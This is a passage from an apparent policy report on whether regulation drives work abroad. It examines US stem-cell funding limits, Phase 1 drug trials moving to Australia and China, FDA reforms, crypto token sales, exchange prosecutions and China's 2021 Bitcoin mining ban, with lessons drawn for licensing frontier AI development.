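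Scientists at the 25 leading American research universities fell behind by less than others (about 33% on average, against 46%) and had almost fully recovered after 2003. These universities could raise private money. Harvard, for example, founded a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had attracted about $50 million from donors by 2006. Papers Americans wrote with foreign colleagues dipped in 2001 but were unaffected afterwards. State money probably did not start the recovery, because little of it had arrived by 2004.

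The method cannot distinguish an American loss from a foreign gain. In the example above, the shortfall would also be 40% if the Americans had published 300 papers on stem cells and the foreigners 500. The method also cannot show whether any scientists moved.

### Why another study found no overall effect

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*. They identified 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published between 1999 and 2010 and compared their authors' countries with those of authors in two unrestricted fields, other stem-cell research and RNA interference. They also classed foreign countries' rules on embryonic stem cells as flexible or constrained. Most countries in the constrained group, which includes Germany, Japan, France and Italy, made at least some of the research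 illegal.

| Share of papers, 1999–2010 | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference (from 1998) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Countries with flexible rules | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Countries with constrained rules | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The American share was at least as high in the restricted field as in the other two. Vakili and colleagues concluded that the policy had no significant aggregate effect on American research, although they noticed a lag in the early 2000s.

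Most of the apparent conflict comes from timing. Only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells appeared in the five years after Thomson's discovery, a period that includes the worst years in Furman and colleagues' results. Suppose a third of those papers were American and the policy had halved American output. Restoring the 14 or so missing papers would raise the American share over the full twelve years from 34% to about 34.5%, so a severe early setback could have had almost no effect on the twelve-year figure.

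Timing does not fully explain the difference between the two studies, because Furman and colleagues still found a 29% shortfall in 2004–2007, when the field was publishing far more. Furman and colleagues also counted citations to the 16 founding papers, which totalled roughly 500 a year, while Vakili and colleagues counted papers on the cells themselves, which averaged about 150 a year. Many of the citing papers must therefore have come from scientists in neighbouring fields who did not work with human embryonic stem cells. The policy may have discouraged this wider group for longer than it did the specialists. Vakili and colleagues' data also run three years further, past the point when Furman and colleagues found the gap had closed.

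Together, the two studies suggest that the policy delayed American research by a few years but did not permanently reduce the country's share. That would be a modest loss in a field where treatments take decades to develop. The same delay would matter much more in frontier AI, where developers worry about falling a few months behind.

### Whether foreign laboratories took up the work

The table also shows that countries with flexible rules produced a much larger share of the papers on embryonic stem cells than of those in the other two fields. Israel and Singapore each produced 4% of the embryonic stem-cell papers and about 1% of the papers in the other fields. But the United States did not lose a corresponding share. Countries with constrained rules fell behind, such as Germany, which produced 4% of the papers on embryonic stem cells and 8% of those on other stem cells.

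Foreign laboratories did make gains in deriving new stem-cell lines, the work that Bush's policy restricted most. Moon and Cho (2014), cited by Vakili and colleagues, found that the American share of derivation papers was about 6% lower than the American share of the whole field. Countries with flexible rules did especially well in derivation between 2002 and 2005. Some of this was deliberate. In interviews for a doctoral thesis, also cited by Vakili and colleagues, several people in China, India and Brazil described American reluctance as an opportunity for their countries. However, derivation made up less than a tenth of the field's papers, so the effect on the total was small.

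American scientists also worked with foreign partners who had access to newer lines. Almost 30% of American papers on human embryonic stem cells had a co-author abroad. Americans chose partners in flexible countries 3.9 times as often as partners in constrained ones, compared with 1.5 times in the other two fields. Many of the Dutch scientists who would not move, or were unsure, said they would collaborate with institutes abroad. Some restricted work can therefore move abroad while the scientist stays at home, and counts of emigrants will not include it.

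### How far the case applies to an AI licence

The low rate of emigration after 2001 is weak evidence of what people do when their only choices are to stop or leave, mainly because Bush's policy left many legal ways to continue at home. A scientist who lost access to federal money could look for a donor, a company or a state programme. An AI developer that was refused a federal licence could not continue by finding another investor or moving from Texas to California, because the work would be illegal throughout the country.

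Germany, Japan and the other constrained countries are a closer parallel to a refused licence than the United States is. Their shares of stem-cell research were less than half their shares of comparable fields. This confirms that a prohibition can suppress research much more than a funding limit does. It does not establish that German or Japanese scientists emigrated, since they could have chosen other topics, as many biologists can.

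A licence would also give people less reason to leave than the stem-cell policy did, because developers can earn one by meeting its conditions. Scientists could not make a new stem-cell line eligible for federal money, since eligibility depended on when the line was derived. For a company that can afford to comply with a licence, staying means extra cost and delay. That is closer to the position of the Harvard scientists who set up separate laboratories than to that of a German scientist facing a ban.

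Unlike frontier AI development, human embryonic stem-cell research was done mostly at universities, which employed about 80% of the scientists in the MEDLINE records. Companies employed fewer than 3%. Academics depend on grants, tenure and colleagues. One professor with a few assistants can rebuild a cell-biology laboratory in another country, whereas a frontier AI developer would have to move far more than its researchers. But a company's managers can decide to relocate a whole team, while university scientists mostly decide individually.

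Much of the work that Bush's policy discouraged continued inside the United States with money from private donors and state governments. If the policy's aim was to reduce the destruction of embryos, this funding probably undermined it more than emigration did. Work that continued this way does not count as leakage, because it stayed in the country, and a licence that bound every American developer would largely prevent it.

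The most direct warning for designers of a licence may come from the months before August 2001, when scientists were still waiting to learn the rules. During that time Pedersen decided to leave and American research began to fall behind. A licensing body that took a year to publish its standards, or changed them unpredictably, could drive away developers who would have been willing to comply.

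## Why early clinical trials moved abroad while drug approval stayed

Most American stem-cell scientists stayed in the country after 2001, but American drug companies have moved many of their first human trials abroad, most often to Australia. This kind of relocation is easy because a company can keep its offices and staff in Boston or San Diego, ship its drug to Melbourne and pay a clinic there to test it. Drug approval has not moved in the same way, because anyone who wants to sell a new medicine to Americans needs permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), wherever they tested it.

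### The American route to a first trial

A Phase 1 trial tests a new drug in a small group of people to find out whether it is safe and at what dose. To start one in the United States, the company behind the drug, called the sponsor, must send the FDA an investigational new drug application (IND) with the results of laboratory and animal tests, details of the manufacturing process and a plan for the trial. The safety studies for the application typically take 12 to 18 months, according to the Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Enhancing Early-Stage Drug Development in the United States*. Congress created the foundation to support the FDA's work, but an industry lobby group, the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, paid for the March 2026 meeting on which the report is based.

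Many sponsors ask to meet FDA staff before they apply. They can wait up to 60 days for the meeting, and an average of 380 days pass between the request and the application. Both figures come from *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a plan by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, to keep early trials in the United States. Sponsors spend much of the 380 days finishing their studies, so the length depends on their pace as well as the FDA's.

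Sponsors also tend to submit more data than the FDA needs. HHS attributes this partly to companies misunderstanding the requirements. In *Make US INDs Great Again* (2026), Alex Harding of the venture capital firm Atlas Venture blames the FDA instead. Harding thinks sponsors know the rules well enough but cannot predict how strictly a reviewer will apply them, so they prepare extra data to avoid a clinical hold, an FDA order not to start the trial.

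The FDA has 30 days after receiving an application to object, and if it doesn't, the trial may go ahead. The sponsor also needs approval from an ethics board and a contract with each hospital or clinic. Harding recalls that sponsors used to arrange these during the FDA's review, so some volunteers received their first dose within days of clearance. Now the first dose comes at least a month or two after clearance, and often more than six months after. HHS puts the extra delay at up to 13 months. Contracts seem to be the slower part. The Reagan-Udall Foundation cites a survey of mostly American trial staff in which only a quarter reported waiting more than 30 days for an ethics decision, but fewer than a fifth finished budget negotiations within 30 days.

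### Australia's notification scheme

Under Australia's Clinical Trial Notification scheme, a sponsor notifies the national drug regulator of a planned trial, but the regulator does not assess the data. An ethics committee reviews the science and the ethics instead. Some riskier biological products still need the regulator's approval. Harding reports that one private non-profit, Bellberry, handles about 40% of the country's ethics reviews, and that trial sites all use a standard contract with almost no room for negotiation. Sponsors, sites and investigators must also carry insurance, so they don't have to argue at each site over who would compensate an injured volunteer.

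| Step | United States | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | 30-day review of the full application | Acknowledges the notification in 5–10 working days |
| Ethics review | Often under 30 days, but slower at some academic centres | 6–8 weeks at private sites, 8–12 weeks at public hospitals |
| Contracts | Sponsor negotiates with each site | Standard agreement |
| Total once the trial plan is ready | 30 days, plus one to 13 months | Under 70 days, according to HHS |

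The 70-day figure is probably a favorable case, since ethics review at a public hospital can take longer than that on its own. Comparing it with the 380 days that American sponsors spend preparing an application would also be misleading, because an Australian committee wants evidence of safety too, although Harding says it will accept less data. After the preparation, the Australian route takes roughly two or three months, and the American one takes from two months to more than a year.

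The FDA's own decision accounts for little of this gap. HHS and Harding agree that the agency's 30-day review is competitive with other countries. Sponsors lose far more time before the review, working out what the FDA will want, and after it, dealing with hospitals. Uncertainty also seems to have contributed to Pedersen's departure from California.

### Relocation to Australia and growth in China

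Sponsors started 18 Phase 1 cancer trials in Australia in 2012 and 75 in 2022. Small North American companies ran most of them, according to the Reagan-Udall Foundation. This is relocation because small companies run 87% of their Phase 1 trials in a single country, so one that chooses Australia usually has no American site. But some of these companies might otherwise have run out of money before reaching a trial, in which case the United States would never have had the work.

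American companies still run most of their Phase 1 trials at home, but the number of INDs has fallen by about 10% since 2020, from 2,182 to 1,960. Harding suspects that first human trials in the United States have fallen further, because the count includes drugs that arrive after a first trial elsewhere. A global slump does not seem to be the cause, since companies worldwide started slightly more Phase 1 trials in 2025 than in 2020. The decline is smaller than a colleague of Harding's suggested in saying, "I don't know anyone who runs their phase 1 trials in the US anymore," a remark Harding calls only slightly exaggerated.

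The rise in China is much larger and has a different source. The number of Phase 1 trials there nearly doubled between 2020 and 2025, from 601 to 1,168 by Harding's count, and China overtook the United States in 2021. But Chinese companies accounted for 77% of all trial starts in China in 2025, and American companies for only 11%. American companies chose China for about 5% of their Phase 1 trial locations that year. Even if all those trials would otherwise have taken place in the United States, relocation would explain only a small part of China's growth.

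China's government did much to produce this growth. It reformed drug regulation in 2015 and increased the number of drug reviewers from 200 in 2017 to 1,300 in 2024. Sponsors in China can now choose between two tracks. In the first, the national drug regulator reviews a full application in 60 working days, or 30 for some innovative drugs. In the second, a hospital can start an investigator-initiated trial once its own ethics committee approves it and the hospital submits a simple filing to the health ministry. Only the first track leads to a licence to sell the drug, but sponsors can use data from a hospital trial in a later application. The hospital track is fast, but the drug regulator sees little of what happens in the trials.

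China's growth counts as foreign substitution only if American rules caused it, which may be true of some of it. Chinese companies made 94 international licensing deals, mergers and acquisitions in 2025, up from 71 the year before, and almost half involved an American partner. The number of deals does not show whether American companies buy drugs that Chinese firms have already tested because testing their own at home would take too long, or because the drugs are good.

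### A falling share of a growing total

Georgetown University's *Over the Past Decade, Early-Stage Drug Innovation Shifted Toward China* (2026) summarises a study, conducted without external funding, that counted early-stage drug programmes worldwide. A programme is one drug in development for one disease, so a drug for two diseases counts twice. The researchers gave the worldwide totals, the Chinese counts and the percentages. The other figures are approximate and calculated from these.

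| Home country of the originating company | 2015 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | about 5,000 (48%) | about 7,000 (37%) |
| China | 829 (8%) | 6,145 (32%) |
| All others | about 4,600 (44%) | about 5,800 (31%) |
| World | 10,417 | 18,999 |

The American share fell by 11 percentage points while the number of American programmes rose by about 40%. If China had stayed at 829 programmes and nothing else had changed, the world total in 2024 would have been about 13,700 and the American share about 51%, slightly higher than in 2015. The American share could therefore have fallen without any American programme leaving.

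The figures do not prove that none left, because the researchers assigned each programme to the country where the originating company had its headquarters and included laboratory work that had not reached human trials. A Boston company's programme therefore counts as American even if the drug is tested in Melbourne. The figures also cannot show how many more programmes American companies would have started if trials at home had been quicker.

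### Cost, speed and the supply of patients

Australian trials are cheap. The Reagan-Udall Foundation puts the cost of a Phase 1 trial there at $1.2–2.5 million, 28% below American levels, and the government refunds 43.5% of eligible spending, even to companies that have no revenue and owe no tax. If all the spending were eligible, the trial would end up costing about 59% less than in the United States. That is close to the foundation's estimate for China and the European Union, where trials cost 50–60% less. (Some of these estimates come from companies that sell trial services, so the savings may be on the generous side.)

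Speed seems to matter as well as cost. Based on cost alone, Europe should have attracted American sponsors about as strongly as Australia and China. Some trials have gone to Europe, but the foundation names Australia and China as the fiercest competitors, and European trials have historically taken several months to start.

Speed matters most to small companies. Those without a product on the market started 68% of all trials in 2025, and many need results in humans before investors will give them more money. If a company spends $500,000 a month on salaries and rent, a six-month delay costs it $3 million, more than an Australian Phase 1 trial costs.

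The supply of patients does little to explain why early trials moved to Australia, whose small population is a drawback for later trials. Phase 1 trials need few people, and many use healthy volunteers. Supply may matter more for cancer trials in China, since American hospitals struggle to recruit. HHS cites a finding that fewer than 5% of American cancer patients are treated in a trial, although more than 70% would be willing. But the United States also has many potential patients, so its recruitment problem seems to be organisational.

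Executives emphasise delay and unpredictability. *Survey Finds US Biotechs Prefer Domestic First-in-Human Trials* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026) reports a survey of 37 American biotech executives by two industry groups, the Biotech Consortium to Accelerate Innovation and MassBio. If the FDA's criteria were consistent and predictable, 76% would rank the United States first for an initial human trial. Under the FDA's historical approach, they ranked Australia above the United States, with average ranks of 2.67 and 4.03. About 73% said sponsors were leaving mainly because of the delays and costs of clinical holds and repeated work.

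This is thin evidence. Each of the 37 respondents accounts for almost three percentage points, and 76% of their companies had fewer than 50 employees, so the results provide little information about large drug makers. The respondents also wanted the FDA to relax some of its requirements, including a limit on doses in early trials, which gave them a reason to stress how much the present rules drive trials abroad. The other 76% figure compares an improved FDA with foreign regulators as they are now, which biases the comparison in favor of the United States. Like the stem-cell surveys, this one recorded preferences, but its answers deserve more weight, mainly because the Australian trial records show that companies did move trials there.

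Small American companies seem to be drawn to Australia mainly by speed and predictability, though the cash refund is also a strong attraction. The simplest explanation for most of the trials in China is that Chinese companies test their drugs at home, since they ran 88% of their trials exclusively there.

### Why approval stayed

A company needs a country's approval to sell a drug there, wherever it tests the drug. The FDA cannot stop an American company from running a trial in Melbourne, but it can keep the drug off the U.S. market. Few companies can afford to give up that market, and over half of all new drugs launch there first, according to HHS. Foreign companies accept the same condition. Trials in the United States of drugs that originated in China rose by 82% between 2019 and 2023, although their owners could have tested them faster and more cheaply at home.

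Approval also gives the FDA some influence over trials abroad. A sponsor that has finished a first trial in Australia will usually include the results when it asks to run the next one in the United States. If FDA reviewers do not trust the data, the sponsor may have to repeat the work. The sponsor therefore has a reason to meet American record-keeping standards from the start, even though no American official can order the clinic to do so. Requiring a licence to release an AI model could put similar pressure on foreign developers.

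The experts at a Duke University meeting in January 2026 wanted the FDA to use this power more. According to DCRI's *As Early-Phase Trials Move Overseas, Experts Urge the U.S. to Act* (2026), they called for inspections or advance certification of trial sites in "countries of concern" and for stronger quality requirements on early foreign data. They worried that standards of informed consent differ and that good practice is hard to verify at sites with little American oversight. Many participants at the Reagan-Udall meeting preferred that the FDA keep accepting foreign data by default and judge doubtful cases individually. They feared that stricter requirements would slow American companies and deprive American patients of useful early warnings about a drug's side effects.

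The conditions on data protect future American patients better than they protect the people in the trial. About 37% of drugs that enter Phase 1 never reach Phase 2, and a sponsor that abandons a drug after a bad Australian trial may never submit anything to the FDA. By then the volunteers have already taken the risk, relying on the Australian ethics committee, the clinic and the compulsory insurance for protection. FDA official Karim Mikhail acknowledges in the agency's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) that it is less able to oversee safety when trials move overseas.

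How much the move abroad matters depends on whom the rule is meant to protect. If it is meant to protect only volunteers in the United States, a trial that moves abroad reduces the risk to them and there is no leakage. If it is meant to protect volunteers everywhere, leakage is the share of trials that move multiplied by the share of protection lost in those trials. Suppose a tenth of trials move to Australia, where review prevents 80% as many injuries as American review would have. Leakage is then 10% × 20%, or 2%. It would be 10% if those trials went somewhere with no safeguards. The 2% figure assumes that only people in the trial can be harmed, which would not be true if a virus escaped.

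American patients lose out when trials move abroad. Those with advanced cancer, for example, may be unable to get an experimental treatment outside a trial and might have to travel overseas for it.

### How fear of offshoring changed American rules

HHS published its TrialBlazer plan in June 2026, citing competitors that were luring early trials away from the United States. Several of its measures ask less of sponsors before a first trial:

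- Sponsors would need to show that a drug stays stable only for the length of the trial, and could leave much of the detailed manufacturing data until later.
- The FDA would accept safety tests in one animal species instead of two in certain cases, or alternatives to animal tests.
- Outside institutions, such as academic medical centres and contract research companies, would help to prepare and review applications, with the FDA keeping the final decision.
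- The FDA is considering a rule that trials at several sites use a single ethics board.

HHS expects the narrower data requirements to save up to 6 to 12 months. It says the changes won't compromise safety, and some of them probably do remove waste. For example, testing a tablet's shelf life for years beyond a two-week trial doesn't make anyone safer. The changes also had motives besides competition. The FDA first proposed the single ethics board in 2022, and reducing animal testing is a goal in its own right.

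The FDA began planning a pilot for the outside reviewers without waiting for Congress, according to *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley. In September the FDA (2026) announced the final design, again citing faster trials in China and Australia, and took applications until 30 October. It planned to choose the reviewers by the end of the year and receive the first submissions in 2027, according to BioCentury (2026).

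Harding doubts that the pilot will help, because it speeds up a review that was already quick and may add a second layer of review. The single ethics board rule may not help much either. Most Phase 1 trials have only one site, so the rule would not directly affect them. In one research network that the Reagan-Udall Foundation cites, using a single board cut the initial review from about 67 days to 24, but the total time rose from 111 days to 123 because the hospitals kept their own checks.

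Other proposals would weaken the FDA's control more directly. The agency has asked Congress for an optional notification route for some Phase 1 trials. House appropriators went further and encouraged it to test a version of the Australian system in which ethics boards at academic centres review lower-risk trials without a full FDA sign-off, according to The FDA Group's *House Appropriators Tell FDA to Accelerate its IND Sign-Off*. Representative Jake Auchincloss, a Democrat, is working with a senior Republican on a bill that would also pilot third-party oversight (Rep. Auchincloss's office, 2026).

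A country that loosens its rules to win back work can lose protection even if very little work has left. If the FDA dropped a useful safeguard to win back a tenth of trials, it would also remove that safeguard from the nine tenths that had stayed. This loss isn't leakage, because the extra risk arises at home. Whether the FDA's changes would cause such a loss depends on which requirements were useful, and the companies and officials promoting the changes have offered little evidence of that beyond their own judgement.

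In November 2025 the FDA also proposed higher fees for companies that ran no Phase 1 trials in the United States, according to BioSpace's *FDA Eyes Higher User Fees for Companies Holding Phase I Studies Abroad*. BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026) reported that the penalty for a first trial overseas would have been $10 million. By April 2026, industry negotiators appeared to have persuaded the agency to offer a discount for domestic trials instead. The current proposal would halve the fee for a new drug application if the sponsor ran at least one early trial in the United States after 1 October 2027.

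The discount is probably too small and too late to change many decisions. An opinion article in BioSpace puts it at about $2.3 million and notes that sponsors would receive it years after choosing where to hold the first trial. By the Reagan-Udall Foundation's success rates for each stage, only about 11% of drugs that enter Phase 1 reach an application (63% × 31% × 58%), so the discount is worth about $260,000 on average. Because reaching an application takes nine years, that is about $110,000 in today's money at an interest rate of 10% a year. Australia's refund on a Phase 1 trial could be worth $500,000 to $1.1 million and arrives years earlier. The $10 million penalty, if the FDA had charged it at the same stage, would have cost sponsors about $480,000 on the same basis and might have made some reconsider.

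Even the discount may not survive. Congress must renew the fee system before it expires in September 2027, and an analyst quoted in Axios' *Trump administration puts "America First" twist on drug reviews* (2026) expected the "America First" provisions to face more uncertainty than the rest of the agreement.

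## How quickly cryptocurrency firms and miners changed countries

Cryptocurrency businesses should be among the easiest to relocate because they need much less from their location than a company testing a drug in Melbourne, which needs a clinic and volunteers there. Bitcoin miners moved quickly, taking about two million machines out of China within months of a ban in 2021, and worldwide mining soon reached a new high. The evidence that American token sellers left after a government warning in 2017 is much weaker. Some cryptocurrency exchanges changed countries, but the United States could still prosecute those that kept American customers.

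### American token sales after July 2017

In an initial coin offering, a start-up raises money by selling digital tokens online. In July 2017 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, published its finding that tokens sold by the DAO, an online investment fund, were securities, the legal category that includes company shares. The SEC's reasoning could apply to many other offerings. Although Congress had passed no new law, anyone selling unregistered tokens to Americans now had more reason to expect legal trouble.

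Sharma, Bhatt and Giri (2026), in *Regulatory Migration to Europe*, examined whether offerings then shifted to Europe, where some countries had friendlier or clearer rules. They counted offerings in eight world regions from January 2014 to December 2021. After the DAO Report, Europe had about 14 more offerings a month relative to the other regions.

| Offerings per month | Before July 2017 | From July 2017 | Increase |
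|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 2.6 | 18.7 | 16.1 |
| Average of the other seven regions | 0.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Difference between the increases | | | 13.9 |

Furman and colleagues applied a similar method to stem-cell papers, but they compared ratios, whereas this estimate compares absolute numbers. Absolute numbers exaggerate the largest region's gains in a boom, and Europe already had 43% of the world's offerings before the report. If the boom had multiplied offerings everywhere by five, Europe would have gained about ten a month and the average other region two, so the estimate would show eight extra offerings a month in Europe even if nobody had moved.

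Offerings grew about 7.2-fold in Europe and 5.4-fold elsewhere. At the slower rate, Europe would have had about 14 offerings a month instead of 19, so the excess was under five a month. A proportional version of Sharma and colleagues' model also implies that offerings grew about a third more in Europe than in other regions. That shift is noticeable but much smaller than the headline figure suggests.

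It also does not show that American issuers left. If many had, North America should have fallen behind the rest of the world. When Sharma and colleagues repeated their calculation with North America in Europe's place, they found a small relative gain of about 1.3 offerings a month, rather than a decline to match Europe's growth. Some American issuers may still have left, since nobody knows how many offerings the United States would have had without the SEC's report.

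The data mostly record where an issuer registered its legal entity. A team in San Francisco that set up a Swiss foundation to sell its tokens would therefore count as European, even if everyone kept working in San Francisco. The estimate falls from 13.9 to 5.7 without Switzerland, Britain, Estonia, Malta, Cyprus and Gibraltar, the countries best known for welcoming such businesses. The drop could reflect issuers moving only their legal registration, but it could also reflect clear rules in those countries encouraging local founders, or issuers coming from Asia. Sharma and colleagues warn against strong causal claims.

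Registering abroad did not necessarily free an issuer from American law, because the rules also depended on who bought the tokens. Some issuers excluded American buyers as a precaution. An American team that registered in Switzerland and turned Americans away would have relocated, at least on paper, but the SEC would still have protected American investors. Sharma and colleagues worry that enforcement by one country may move risk without reducing it, which is a fair concern about investors outside the United States.

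### The Asian bans two months later

China banned initial coin offerings on 4 September 2017, and South Korea followed on 29 September. *Ban, Boom, and Echo! Entrepreneurship and Initial Coin Offerings*, by Bellavitis, Cumming and Vanacker, studied offerings in up to 108 other countries between 2015 and 2019. After allowing for the earlier trend, the price of Bitcoin, public interest and several other factors, it found that the number of offerings in those countries jumped by 83% in the quarter after the bans and then fell by 21% a quarter. At those rates the jump would have disappeared within three quarters.

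Bellavitis and colleagues suggest that founders in other countries hurried to sell their tokens before their own governments imposed similar bans. They favor this over the more obvious explanation, that Chinese and Korean issuers went elsewhere. The ratings give their view some support, because careful projects are harder to rush than thinly planned ones. Offerings with very low ratings from expert reviewers rose by 133%, while the number with high ratings barely changed. The total amount raised did not jump, so investors do not seem to have shared the founders' hurry.

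However, the study cannot rule out relocation. An issuer who moved from Shanghai to Singapore would add one to Singapore's count, as would a local founder who rushed to issue a token. The bans also took effect at the same moment for everyone, so the study has no unaffected group of countries for comparison. Other changes in the token market that autumn could have contributed to the jump if the controls missed them.

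One such change was the SEC's DAO Report, which came out in the same quarter as the bans. Sharma and colleagues and Bellavitis and colleagues therefore attribute parts of the same surge to different governments, and neither study can easily separate the two effects. In Bellavitis and colleagues' data, the United States had 101 offerings in the last quarter of 2017, the most for any country in any quarter. American token sales were evidently still booming several months after the SEC's warning.

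If Bellavitis and colleagues are right about the longer decline, the bans reduced activity even in countries that had not banned token sales, presumably because founders and investors there concluded that such sales were disreputable or would soon be illegal. This is the opposite of leakage, and someone who favours AI licensing might hope for a similar effect. But token sales were a speculative craze and might well have collapsed in 2018 and 2019 without the bans.

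### Exchanges and their American customers

Cryptocurrency exchanges have more to move than token sellers because they need staff, bank accounts and customers' trust, but they don't need a factory or laboratory. Binance launched in China in 2017 and moved to Japan when the Chinese government closed domestic exchanges that September. In 2018, after Japan's regulator warned it for operating without a licence, Binance announced a move to Malta. It became the world's largest exchange during these years, so changing countries does not seem to have held it back.

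The moves did not protect Binance from US prosecution. According to court documents summarised in FX News Group's *Binance agrees to pay over $4B for US law violations*, Binance had sought high-volume customers, including Americans, and admitted putting growth and profits ahead of compliance with American law. The IRS's *Binance and CEO plead guilty to federal charges in $4 billion resolution* (2023) records that in November 2023 the company pleaded guilty to charges including failure to register as a money transmitter and agreed to pay over $4 billion. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, a Canadian citizen, also pleaded guilty and resigned as chief executive.

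Prosecutors used the same approach against exchanges whose operators were based in the Seychelles. The company behind OKX admitted processing more than $1 trillion in transactions for American customers without a licence and agreed to penalties of more than $504 million, according to Claims Journal's *OKX to Pay $500 Million After Guilty Plea for Crypto Crime* (2025). KuCoin's operator also pleaded guilty to unlicensed money transmission, and its penalties came to nearly $300 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Kucoin Pleads Guilty To Unlicensed Money Transmission Charge*.

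These licensing cases show that a government can enforce a condition for access to its market against a company with no headquarters on its territory. Prosecutors could pursue an unlicensed AI developer in the same way, but with less success if its executives never travelled to countries that cooperate with the United States.

But enforcement was slow. Binance served American customers for up to six years before its guilty plea. OKX had operated since at least 2017 but pleaded guilty only in February 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *OKX Pleads Guilty To Violating U.S. Anti-Money Laundering Laws*. Its penalty was about five cents for every $100 that its American customers traded, which may have been tolerable, depending on what OKX earned in fees. A large fine can make up for some financial offences years later, but it would do little about a dangerous AI model that had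 been on sale for all those years.

### China's mining ban

Bitcoin miners around the world run machines that compete to add each new batch of transactions to a shared record, which takes the place of accounts kept by a central bank. The machines compete by guessing the answer to a numerical puzzle, and the winner receives new bitcoins. A miner's chance of winning depends on how many guesses its machines make, and its main running cost is electricity.

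Chinese miners were already used to moving. Each year many took their machines from Xinjiang, in the north-west, to Sichuan, in the south-west, where the rainy season made hydroelectric power cheap. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) reported that Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9% to 61.1% during the 2020 rainy season, while Xinjiang's fell from 55.1% to 9.6%. Rauchs worked at the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which estimates each country's share of mining from location data supplied by mining pools, groups of miners who combine their computing power and divide the rewards. The pools in its sample covered about 37% of the worldwide network.

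| Share of worldwide computing power | China | United States | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| April 2021 | 46% | 16.8% | 8.2% |
| August 2021 | 0% (reported) | 35.4% | 18.1% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 37.8% | 13.2% |
| June 2026 (Hashrate Index) | 12.2% | 36.7% | about 1.6% |

China's share of mining fell by almost 30 percentage points before the ban. Some of this decline may have come from miners moving abroad because they expected a ban. Rauchs told fDi Intelligence that miners had seen for about a year and a half that political and regulatory risks made China less attractive than other countries. Bit Digital, a listed mining company, began moving its machines to the United States in March 2020. But the Cambridge figures do not separate such moves from the growth of mining elsewhere.

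The authorities closed the mines in June 2021. On 18 June, officials in Sichuan announced that they would find and shut down mining operations, and other provinces did much the same. Analysts cited in Fortune (2021) estimated that more than 70% of China's mining capacity went offline in one week. Worldwide computing power fell by 38% that month (Rauchs, 2021, *Geographic shift*). This fall is the best evidence that most Chinese miners stopped, because miners who kept running and lied about their location would still have counted towards the worldwide total.

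The Bitcoin network's computing power reached its low point of 57 exahashes per second on 27 June 2021. (An exahash is a billion billion guesses.) By 21 December it had risen to 194, almost its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it set a record of 248, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). The total recovered within about eight months, even though the ban came from China, which had recently hosted most of the world's mining.

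### How the machines moved and who replaced them

Miners had a strong reason to move quickly. By one estimate in South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year*, each idle machine cost its owner about $27 a day in lost profit. At that rate, a company with 100,000 machines would lose about $80 million in a month. By November, 14 of the largest mining companies had moved more than two million machines to the United States, Canada, Kazakhstan and Russia, according to a Financial Times count that fDi Intelligence cites.

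The rise in the American share of global mining overstates how much mining moved there from China. If every machine in China had shut down in April 2021 and nothing else had changed, the American share would have risen from 16.8% to about 31% because the global total would have shrunk. Most of the rise to 35.4% by August could therefore have happened without any machines moving from China to the United States. The growth in American computing power, from 26 exahashes per second in June 2021 to 71 in January 2022, is stronger evidence of relocation.

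Some of that growth was probably foreign substitution. Bitcoin releases new coins at a roughly fixed rate, however many machines are running, so when some miners stop, the others earn more. After a 38% drop in computing power, each remaining machine could expect about 61% more bitcoin (1 ÷ 0.62) once the network had adjusted the difficulty of the puzzle. Miners outside China therefore had an immediate reason to plug in old machines and order new ones. An AI developer that lost a competitor would gain some of its customers, but would not automatically receive all of its income.

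Some host countries became less welcoming. Kazakhstan took in many of the miners who left China but suffered power cuts that winter. It then raised taxes on mining and pursued unregistered operators, and by 2026 it had dropped out of the top ten mining countries. A government that attracts an industry with cheap power and light rules may change those terms once the industry arrives.

Whether this amounts to leakage depends on the ban's purpose. China's stated reasons were financial stability and energy conservation, according to LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*. A machine that moved to Texas no longer used Chinese electricity, so its departure helped save power in China. But greenhouse gases do harm wherever they are emitted. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance cites research suggesting that the ban worsened Bitcoin's environmental footprint. If so,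 leakage was above 100% when judged against the goal of cutting emissions. Miners who had used Sichuan's hydroelectric power for part of the year lost access to it when they moved abroad.

### Mining that stayed in China

The zero share reported for China in July and August 2021 was too low. In September its share reappeared at 22.3%, and the Cambridge centre doubted that anyone could have built so much hidden capacity in a month. More likely, many miners had kept going, or had soon restarted, while routing their internet traffic through other countries. In August, Ireland and Germany each appeared to have more than 4% of the world's mining, although the centre knew of no significant mining in either. Their shares fell after China's reappeared.

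Some of the mining counted as American may also have been disguised mining in China. The American share dropped from 35.4% in August to 27.7% in September, which implies that absolute computing power in the United States fell by about a tenth in the same month that China's reappeared in the data. American miners had no obvious reason to switch off machines that month. If some of the apparent growth abroad that summer was in China, miners left more slowly at first than the data suggest, and part of the early recovery in worldwide computing power came from miners who had stayed in China.

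Miners avoided detection by using small, scattered sites and electricity from outside the public grid. An industry insider told the South China Morning Post that they tried not to draw too much power from a single spot. Sales figures, which don't depend on internet addresses that miners can disguise, support the location data. Coinspeaker's *China's Underground Bitcoin Mining Rebounds to 14% of Global Hashrate Despite Ban* reports that China provided 2.8% of the revenue of Canaan, a large maker of mining machines, in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024.

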